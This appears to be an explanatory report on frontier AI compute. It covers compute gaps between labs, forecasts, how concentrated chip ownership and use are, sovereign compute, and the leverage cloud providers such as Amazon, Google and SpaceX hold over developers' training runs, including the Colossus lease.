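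Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab can overcome a tenfold compute disadvantage. Inventing better algorithms seems unlikely to be enough, since richer labs can run more experiments. They can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

A poorer lab can instead copy what others discover. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But copying takes time, and richer labs can also copy poorer ones.

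Training on the outputs of a stronger model, often called distillation, probably helps most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The evidence for its value is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI's essay concludes that the technique could reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold but probably can't close a tenfold gap.

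The delay between frontier models and their followers fits that conclusion. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. Kimi K3's delay is typical. In July it reached a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed in March. Compute may therefore be better at predicting who reaches a level of capability first than who reaches it within half a year. If distillation explains part of the catching up, the followers also benefit from compute that the leaders paid for.

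### Pauses and unreleased models

A developer doesn't always use all the compute it can access. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for safety reasons, but the pauses didn't reduce their accessible compute, which includes idle chips. Accessible compute is therefore best understood as a limit on what a developer can do.

Short pauses should have little effect on a comparison like the one above. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a lab that lost a full month of progress would score about 1.2 points lower, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the five scores. A long pause would matter more, as would a decision to keep a finished model private. Public benchmarks would then understate what the lab had achieved with its compute.

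### From compute to forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. They started with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that spending would then continue to grow at its 2029–2030 rate and that the amount of computation each dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace.

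If the old trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it would happen during the slow period.

The forecast extends a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so faster recent progress would bring both dates forward. It also assumes compute is the bottleneck in algorithmic research. If AI systems could do researchers' work and get much more out of the same experiments, capability might accelerate even as compute growth slowed.

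The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's later plan for 30 GW by 2030, under which its power would grow 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year after 2027. In 2024 and 2025, better chips made OpenAI's computing capacity grow about a third faster than its power. If that continues, its compute would double every 13 to 15 months. OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so if R&D keeps its share of total compute, its horizons would also double about every 13 to 15 months, roughly half as fast as before.

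Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, but for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which can't go on indefinitely. Once their share stops growing, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

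A lab's accessible compute in the months before release is the best public figure for predicting the capability of its next model. The portion used for R&D is a better predictor, if the lab discloses it, and good evidence about the actual training run is better than either. Any forecast should have wide margins of error, because models from the same developer have differed in efficiency by more than the five labs differ in compute.

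A lab's fleet may grow several-fold over two years, so a forecaster looking that far ahead should start with accessible compute and add the capacity that suppliers are already building. Growth in compute spending is a useful check on announced plans. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic's spending would rise from about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025 to about 74% in 2027. OpenAI's lead would shrink in relative terms, although OpenAI described it as widening in its memo.

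For later years, current contracts are a weak guide, since labs will sign many new ones. Global chip production and each lab's ability to pay for chips matter more. Owned compute is also more useful here, because a parent company can give its lab a larger share. If Google had given DeepMind every AI chip it had running at the end of 2025, the lab would have had about 3.4 million H100e, nearly twice as much as OpenAI. Commitments to cloud customers would have prevented such a sudden change, but Google could increase DeepMind's share over several years.

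## Is AI compute more concentrated by owner or by user?

At the end of 2025, AI compute was more concentrated by owner than by user. Five companies owned 71% of the capacity of all AI chips sold, while the five leading US labs used about 38% of the capacity in operation. The labs' share may rise quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world.

### Who owns the chips

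The five owners are the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, including those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of 20 million sold |
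|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 1 | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 3.3 | 16% |

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI credits every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, because it knows of no outside buyers who had received any. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and doesn't publish what each one bought. Nvidia has said several times that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the companies spent on equipment. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data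 center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less for each one. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then:

hyperscalers' chips per dollar ÷ average chips per dollar = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get about 3% to 6% more chips than their spending suggests. Together, they own about 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity. Their share of all AI chips is higher because it includes TPUs and Trainium chips.

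Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures for late 2025 are partly extrapolated. The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five together made up only slightly more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue, and other customers led its growth. Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies partly to keep a few large buyers from dominating its market.

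Other published figures for the hyperscalers' share are lower. Epoch AI once put it at "about two-thirds", and Network World reported "more than 60%" in April 2026. The likely reason is an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under Oracle and under "Other", which added about 1 million H100e to the world total. With that extra million, the five companies' share would be 68%, and the share without Oracle would be 63%, which may explain Network World's figure.

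Revised estimates of chip sales can have similar effects. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales, which lowered Amazon's share from nearly 16% to 12.5%.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's central compute estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on whether the world total includes chips not yet installed.

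| World total at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 | 9% | 15% | 31% |
| In operation, if installation takes one quarter | 16 | 11% | 18% | 38% |
| In operation, if it takes two quarters | 12 | 15% | 24% | 51% |

The labs' figures describe working chips, so comparing them with chips in operation makes more sense. Epoch AI uses the same comparison to arrive at 10% to 15% for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an older total of "more than 15 million" chips sold. Dividing the labs' compute by 15 million gives 41%, but that total probably describes an earlier date than the labs' figures.

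The 51% in the last row is too high. If installation takes two quarters, Google and Meta also have fewer working chips to give their labs. At the low end of the ranges in Epoch AI's model, 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running. The five labs would then have had about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million.

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the labs' total is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of the 16 million. Chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise that share by up to 3 percentage points.

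The result also depends on whether "user" means a lab or a whole company. Google used about 0.7 million H100e outside DeepMind, for advertising and other business, and Meta used about 0.8 million outside its AI lab. With these included, Google's own use was about 2.3 million and Meta's about 1.8 million, both more than OpenAI's. Counted this way, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI used about 48% of the 16 million. These may not be the five largest users, because Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models and disclose little about how much compute they use. Epoch AI's estimates also leave out Chinese developers.

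So the top five users have a smaller share of AI compute than the top five owners under any of these definitions. The difference is too large for most of the uncertainty to explain, but it's smaller than the gap between 71% and 31%.

### Why the two shares can't be added

Both counts include rented chips, one under the owner and the other under the user. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 came mainly from Amazon and Google. The table is based on the assumptions that Amazon supplied 0.70 million H100e and Google 0.49 million, and that about three-quarters of Amazon's chips were in operation. The other figures are Epoch AI's central estimates.

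| Owner (million H100e) | Used by DeepMind | Used by Anthropic | All other uses | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.58 | 0.49 | 1.35 | 3.42 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| User's total | 1.58 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 5.32 |

The right-hand column shows compute by owner, and the bottom row shows it by user. Each adds up to 5.32 million H100e. But adding together the compute of Google, Amazon, DeepMind and Anthropic would give 8.09 million, because 2.77 million H100e would appear twice. The same double counting at world level would give the five hyperscalers and five labs a combined 109% of all compute.

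Most of the labs' compute is part of the hyperscalers' 71%. SpaceXAI had about 0.6 million H100e, mostly its own, and CoreWeave had about 0.8 million running. Even if OpenAI had rented all of CoreWeave's compute, hyperscalers would still have owned about 4.7 million of the five labs' 6.1 million, ignoring smaller cloud companies. At most about 80% of the world's compute was therefore either owned by hyperscalers or used by the five labs.

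Some chips pass through a third company between the owner and the user. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. In early 2026, 45% of CoreWeave's revenue came from its largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft. Chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave and rents out again are counted as CoreWeave's by owner and as the final customer's by user, so neither count reflects Microsoft's control over them.

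### Measuring concentration with one number

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

One company with the whole market gives 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares give 1,000. Squaring the market shares makes large companies count for much more than small ones.

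By owner, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI compute at the end of 2025 is about 1,260, of which Google contributes about 620 and Microsoft about 300. This calculation assumes that Chinese companies and all other owners not counted individually are too small to affect the index. CoreWeave was probably the sixth-largest owner, so even if all of those companies were as large as CoreWeave, the index would be only about 1,350. Both figures are below 1,800, the level above which a market is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

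Measured by user, the five labs contribute about 325 to the concentration index, based on the 16 million H100e in operation. Including all of Google's and Meta's own use raises this to about 525. The users of the remaining 52% of the world's compute are mostly unknown, but even if each were the size of Anthropic, the index would be only about 910.

These results depend on how the market is defined. Among the five labs alone, the index is about 2,220, close to the minimum of 2,000 for any five companies. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the index well for compute that is for rent. Meta had no cloud business in 2025 and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for other uses, but how Microsoft and Amazon split theirs is unknown.

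The index also treats every company as independent, though Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. It treats all compute as equally available, but a competitor of Anthropic could hardly have rented Project Rainier's Indiana campus, which counts toward Amazon's share. If Anthropic had already taken over Colossus 1 by the end of 2025, the index by owner would not have changed, but the index by user would have risen by about 18 points.

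The biggest omission from the counts above is probably shared suppliers. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the 20 million H100e, so its share alone would contribute at least 4,200 to an index by chip designer, and Google's TPUs would add about 350. Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI count as four separate companies, but a problem with Nvidia's production would affect them all at once.

### Could two labs end up with most of the world's compute?

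In May 2026, Epoch AI published what it called a naive illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% in about five.

The starting share has little effect on when the share reaches 80%, and the gap between the two growth rates matters far more. Starting from 15% instead of 24%, the two ends of the range above, delays that point from 4.2 years to 5.8.

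| Two labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4.9-fold | 3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 7.3 | 14.5 |

Epoch AI's estimates imply the 4.9-fold growth for 2025, when the two labs' compute rose from about 0.6 to 2.9 million H100e. That rate isn't a safe basis for a forecast, because Anthropic's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from different methods. The 2.6-fold figure is a more recent estimate of world growth. The last row applies OpenAI's plans for 2027 to both labs and assumes that chip efficiency improves about as much as before. On those plans, the labs' share would hardly grow.

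The evidence suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will grow fast in 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which would roughly quadruple their compute again, measured in H100 equivalents. But people familiar with Anthropic's plans expected it to have less.

The illustration requires everyone else's compute growth to slow sharply in the later years. If the world total triples each year and the two labs' compute quadruples, everyone else's grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth. "Everyone else" includes Google and Meta, which used about a quarter of the world's operating compute for their own purposes at the end of 2025. If they kept that share, OpenAI and Anthropic could not exceed about 75%. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the remaining cloud capacity, although the Colossus deal shows that a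 lab with enough money can sometimes take over compute that a competitor was using.

An 80% share within five years therefore looks unlikely, but 40% within a few years is plausible. That could be enough to make AI compute more concentrated by user than by owner. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 25%, as they do in the illustration after a little over three years, they would together contribute 1,250 to the index by user, about as much as the whole index by owner today.

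The two counts may also start to overlap as developers buy their own chips. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy about 1 GW of TPUs for 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. If Epoch AI credits those chips to Anthropic, the hyperscalers' share of owned compute will fall, even though Google designed the chips and Anthropic might otherwise have rented them from Google. If it credits them to the financing companies that buy some of Anthropic's chips, ownership will look even more dispersed, although the chips will have the same user.

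### Three maps of national compute

A country's share of AI compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. Oracle rents chips to ByteDance, for example, and reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centers outside China. If one of those data centers is also outside the United States, its chips count toward a third country by location, the United States by owner, and China by user.

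The best data is on owners. US hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX owned about 78% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, and other American owners hold part of the rest. Chinese companies officially bought just over 5%, a share that Epoch AI says has fallen over time. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought another 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Including those chips would raise China's share to about 7% to 13%. Neither share includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so China's share by user is higher still.

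Epoch AI doesn't track where all these chips are. US hyperscalers often build abroad, which lowers the American share of chips by location. Research on the distribution of data centers, summarised in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), divides countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" whose infrastructure mainly supports running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. These categories describe location, and the same paper warns that location can overstate a country's control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains.

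Governments often want "sovereign" compute but mean different things by it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the term can mean capacity located in a country, or capacity that is also owned by a company or group from that country. Foreign ownership can expose a country to price rises and political interference even when the data center is on its own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines the distinction between location and ownership in a review of 775 data centers outside the United States.

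Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" more loosely. These projects provided about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Companies own most of them, though governments generally promote them. The chips are American designs, so a country that owns the data center still depends on Nvidia for replacements. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers". On that view, most sovereign AI projects are somewhere in the middle.

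### Market power, races and control

The count by owner is the better starting point for assessing market power, because a developer that needs to rent 500,000 chips has few possible suppliers, and the owners set the price. But the 71% includes Meta's chips and those that Google keeps for itself, which other developers can't rent. A competition authority would need to know how much compute each company offers for rent, and ideally how much of it existing customers have already reserved.

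The count by user is better for judging a race between labs, because the race depends on how many developers are close enough to the leader to challenge it. At the end of 2025, DeepMind had about 91% as much compute as OpenAI, Anthropic 68%, Meta's lab 57% and SpaceXAI 35%. The count by owner would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratios between the labs' compute are also more useful here than their shares of the world total, since all five shares could double without changing how close the race is.

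People who worry that a few companies will control AI need both counts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned over half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, whereas it would take at least five companies to reach half by use. Owners don't normally choose what their customers train, but they can prevent the training by withdrawing the chips. If a lab rents from a single provider, either company could stop a project, so the number of companies whose cooperation is needed may be larger than either count, or smaller if the provider also owns part of the lab.

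## What power do cloud providers have over the training of their customers' models?

Cloud providers control much of what a customer's training run needs. They can end a contract, give scarce chips to someone else first, raise the price or ask for exclusive rights. Some also design chips that nobody else rents out, learn their customers' plans in advance, or invest in a customer while selling a rival model. How much power this gives them depends on the contract, what other capacity the customer can find, and what the provider would lose by using that power.

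### Ending a contract

A provider can take its chips back when the contract allows it. Most large contracts don't allow this for years. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, for example, runs until 2036. SpaceX's cloud contracts give customers much less security. They typically last three years, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

A contract with a 90-day notice period gives the provider more power over a developer's future models than over the one in training. Ninety days is about as long as a large training run, so a developer that received notice shortly after starting one could still finish most or all of it. The next run would be a bigger problem, because a very large new data center takes more than a year to build.

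If a developer lost chips, its research and training would probably suffer more than its customers would. Suppose it uses a third of its compute to serve customers and two-thirds for R&D, roughly as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, and then loses a third of the total. If it keeps serving every customer, its R&D compute falls by half. It would have a strong reason to keep serving them, since their payments cover the bills for its remaining chips.

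Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its other infrastructure might not make up for the loss of a large site, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's AI business had built the site to train its Grok models but had since moved that work to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of slow communication and mismatched chips. The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2.

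SpaceX was about to go public and described the terms in its prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, quotes the final version of 12 June. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, with a reduced fee in May and June. After the first three months, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

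Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had given a different account on X on 28 May. He called the deal a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports. The version of the prospectus available at the time mentioned the notice period but no six-month lease, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*.

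The two accounts are closer than they look. Under the June prospectus, the earliest possible exit was about 180 days after the start (three months plus 90 days). Read literally, Musk's post would have guaranteed Anthropic at least 270 days, because neither side could have given notice until day 180.

Three weeks earlier, Musk had also written that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The companies' announcement mentioned no such right, and it was unclear whether the contract did (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). SpaceX didn't file the agreements themselves, so outsiders can't check.

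| Subject | SpaceX's filings and letter to the regulator | Musk's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Payments through May 2029 | 180 days, possibly years |
| Exit | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice after 180 days |
| Who wanted the exit right | SpaceX negotiated for it | SpaceX asked for the short term |
| If SpaceX needs the chips | It could use them for its own models after the deal ended | It "might need it back at some point" |
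| If Anthropic's AI harms humanity | Nothing in the terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes | SpaceX can reclaim the compute |

SpaceX sent the letter in the table to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 1 June to explain why it had not filed the agreements. A company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX argued that it didn't depend on these, partly because either side could leave without penalty and because other customers would quickly take the chips, given the shortage.

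SpaceX's official statements therefore support the most important part of what Musk posted, that SpaceX could withdraw the chips for any reason. Once SpaceX can cancel with notice, it doesn't need to show that Anthropic's AI has harmed anyone. The disputed right to reclaim the compute would matter only if it let SpaceX act immediately, or during a period when neither side could otherwise cancel.

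The first 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended on about 2 November 2026. Neither company left the deal, because Anthropic and SpaceX had already replaced its terms. Anthropic wrote in its October prospectus that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms that extend into 2029. It expected to have all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then, two and a half times the June rate.

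The new terms also postponed the earliest date on which either side can give notice to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so SpaceX can't take the chips back before about April and the end of May, respectively. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports the same spending limit and 90-day notice period from Anthropic's filing of 10 November. On 23 November, Musk said that Anthropic could seek another 10 GW from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

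### Deciding who gets new chips first

A provider can also limit a customer's training by giving new chips to somebody else, even if the customer keeps the ones it already uses. Developers are vulnerable to this because they grow so fast. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, three-quarters of what it expects to use in a year's time is capacity it doesn't have yet. Some of that will be under contract, but deliveries are often late, and a provider that can't supply everyone on time must choose which customers to supply first.

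Google has to choose how to divide new TPUs between DeepMind and outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus warns that large cloud providers might favour their own AI products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning isn't evidence that any provider has done so. Such favouritism would be hard to prove from outside, since a provider could usually blame a delay on construction or power.

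A cloud provider's lenders sometimes decide whether it can deliver compute. Some of Anthropic's suppliers borrow money to buy chips, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that without this financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). A lender that has never dealt with Anthropic could therefore delay an Anthropic training run by refusing a supplier a loan.

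### Raising the price

The Colossus lease gives some idea of what a developer will pay when it needs chips immediately. Colossus 1 held the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s. If the roughly 105,000 additional chips were GB200s from Colossus 2, Anthropic was renting about 542,000 H100e in total, which gives:

price = $1.25 billion ÷ (542,000 × 730 hours a month) ≈ $3.16 per H100e-hour

Epoch AI's central price for large cloud contracts in late 2025 was $1.34. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would bring that to about $1.74. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid around 80% more than a typical long-term customer, though the fee may cover other services.

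Analysts hadn't expected such a high price. The day after the announcement, before the companies disclosed the terms, Roytburg reported an estimate from Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research that the Colossus 1 deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. That implies $1.24 to $1.65 per H100e-hour, close to the usual range.

At nearly twice the price, a fixed research budget buys only slightly more than half as much training. Long fixed-price contracts protect a developer from this, but only for capacity it has already ordered. Anthropic could afford to pay because its revenue was growing quickly. A developer with less money might have had to postpone a training run.

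### Exclusive rights: Microsoft and OpenAI

Under an exclusive contract, a customer can't turn to another provider even when one has chips available. A right of first refusal is weaker, because the customer can buy new capacity elsewhere, but only if the provider declines to supply it. This can still slow the customer down. It may also discourage other providers, who have little reason to spend months preparing an offer that the favoured provider can take over.

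Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it first invested in the company. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had exchanged exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal. It gave up that right in October 2025 as part of OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies renegotiated again in April 2026, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models.

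In less than a year, Microsoft thus lost its formal control over where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's demand had probably become too large for one provider to meet, or at least to want to meet alone. But OpenAI made the $250 billion commitment in return, which keeps a lot of its business with Microsoft.

A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received various combinations of equity, revenue shares, exclusivity and rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

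The FTC's staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers, make it expensive for developers to change providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. Their report was a study and accused nobody of breaking the law. Some of its findings are out of date because it appeared just as Microsoft and OpenAI were starting to change their terms.

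### Chips that only one provider rents out

Even a customer without an exclusive contract may find it hard to leave if its software runs on chips that no other provider offers. For Anthropic, those are mainly Amazon's Trainium chips. If Amazon withdrew them, Anthropic would have to find other chips during a shortage and adapt its software to them.

Anthropic already uses several kinds of chips, so it has more experience than most developers in moving work between them. A developer that uses only Nvidia chips can change providers more easily, since many companies rent them out, but it depends more on Nvidia.

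A developer can also reduce a provider's control by buying chips, as Anthropic has started to do. Google can't raise the rent on TPUs that Anthropic owns or leases from a financing company, but Anthropic would still need Google's cooperation to get the next generation.

### Knowing a customer's plans

A provider knows how many chips a customer has ordered, when they will arrive and how long the contract lasts. It can usually also see how much power the chips use. It can calculate an upper limit on the size of the customer's largest training run from the number of chips and the days available, without seeing the model or the data.

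This information would be valuable to the several providers that compete with their customers. If Google learns that Anthropic will take over a large new site in six months, it can guess when Anthropic's next big training run might start. It could then adjust DeepMind's plans or keep more TPUs for itself. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies can also see its pricing and commercial terms. Confidentiality clauses may restrict who inside a provider can use such information, but outsiders can't tell how well they work.

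### Investing in a customer while competing with it

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions, Hindustan Times reports. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion that depends on performance targets. Anthropic can also draw up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google in convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Anthropic needs large sums to pay for compute, so an investor that could withhold money would have some influence over training even if it supplied no chips.

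The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Amazon and Google accounted for 47% of its revenue in 2025. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A provider could promote its own models in its marketplace instead of Claude, which would leave Anthropic with less money for training. The prospectus says that relying on a few such companies "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest".

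Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic give them less control than the size of their investments suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Zvi notes that Amazon and Google will hold such shares. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the two companies can't outvote them on what to train and would have to use their contracts to influence it.

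### What holds providers back

Anthropic rents compute from at least six companies, so no single provider can stop all of its training. But a developer with many suppliers can still depend heavily on one of them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a customer that SpaceX calls "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic, whose total compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter was about $9.9 billion.

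If Bloomberg is right and both companies recorded the payments the same way, about half of Anthropic's compute spending went to SpaceX. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's chips, given how much it charged. Even so, Anthropic could hardly have replaced that capacity quickly.

A cloud provider can also depend on its customer. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would have accounted for two-thirds of that revenue if all its payments had gone to the division. The article treats Anthropic's right to leave in 2027 as a risk for SpaceX.

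SpaceX argued in its letter to the SEC that it could easily find other customers. The shortage makes this believable, and Google reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing capacity. But a customer that pays $3.1 billion a month would be harder to replace, especially if demand for chips had fallen. The same 90-day clause would then mostly benefit Anthropic, which could leave or demand a lower price.

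Take-or-pay contracts also limit a provider's power. If Amazon cut Anthropic off without a contractual reason, it would risk losing the rest of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum and probably risk a lawsuit. However, Anthropic has almost no right to cancel, so it can't easily threaten to leave to get better treatment. A provider might give such a customer late deliveries or slow support without breaching the contract.

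Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic. Before damaging the company, they would have to weigh any benefit to their own models against what they would lose in rent and in the value of those stakes. Their incentive not to harm Anthropic seems strong for now, but it would weaken if either provider came to believe that its own lab was close to winning the whole market.

Hindustan Times describes no comparable SpaceX stake in Anthropic, and SpaceX trains competing models. In May, Roytburg reported that the investor Gene Munster saw an 80% chance that the Colossus deal would still exist in two years. Munster's main doubt was about Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months before renting it a data center.

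### Has a provider ever stopped a training run?

There seems to be no public case of a provider stopping a customer's training run. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but those were the developers' own decisions.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that providers don't interfere. Compute contracts are mostly confidential, and a developer trying to raise money has little reason to announce that a supplier has let it down. If a provider refuses to supply more chips, the affected training run may never start, and nobody outside the two companies would know it had been planned.

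Providers have cut off customers for other reasons. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports about mass surveillance. Microsoft objected to a particular use but did not end its whole relationship with the ministry.

Doing the same to a training run would be harder to justify, because a run in progress has not yet harmed anyone and a provider that rents out chips may not know what the customer is training. The provider could still shut down the chips, but it would have to rely on the contract or persuade a court that the danger was serious enough. If the right Musk claims is in the contract, it would avoid part of this difficulty, but the two companies would still have to agree on what counts as harming humanity.

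### Government pressure through providers

A government that wanted to influence a developer might also pressure the developer's compute suppliers. The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how this could begin. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

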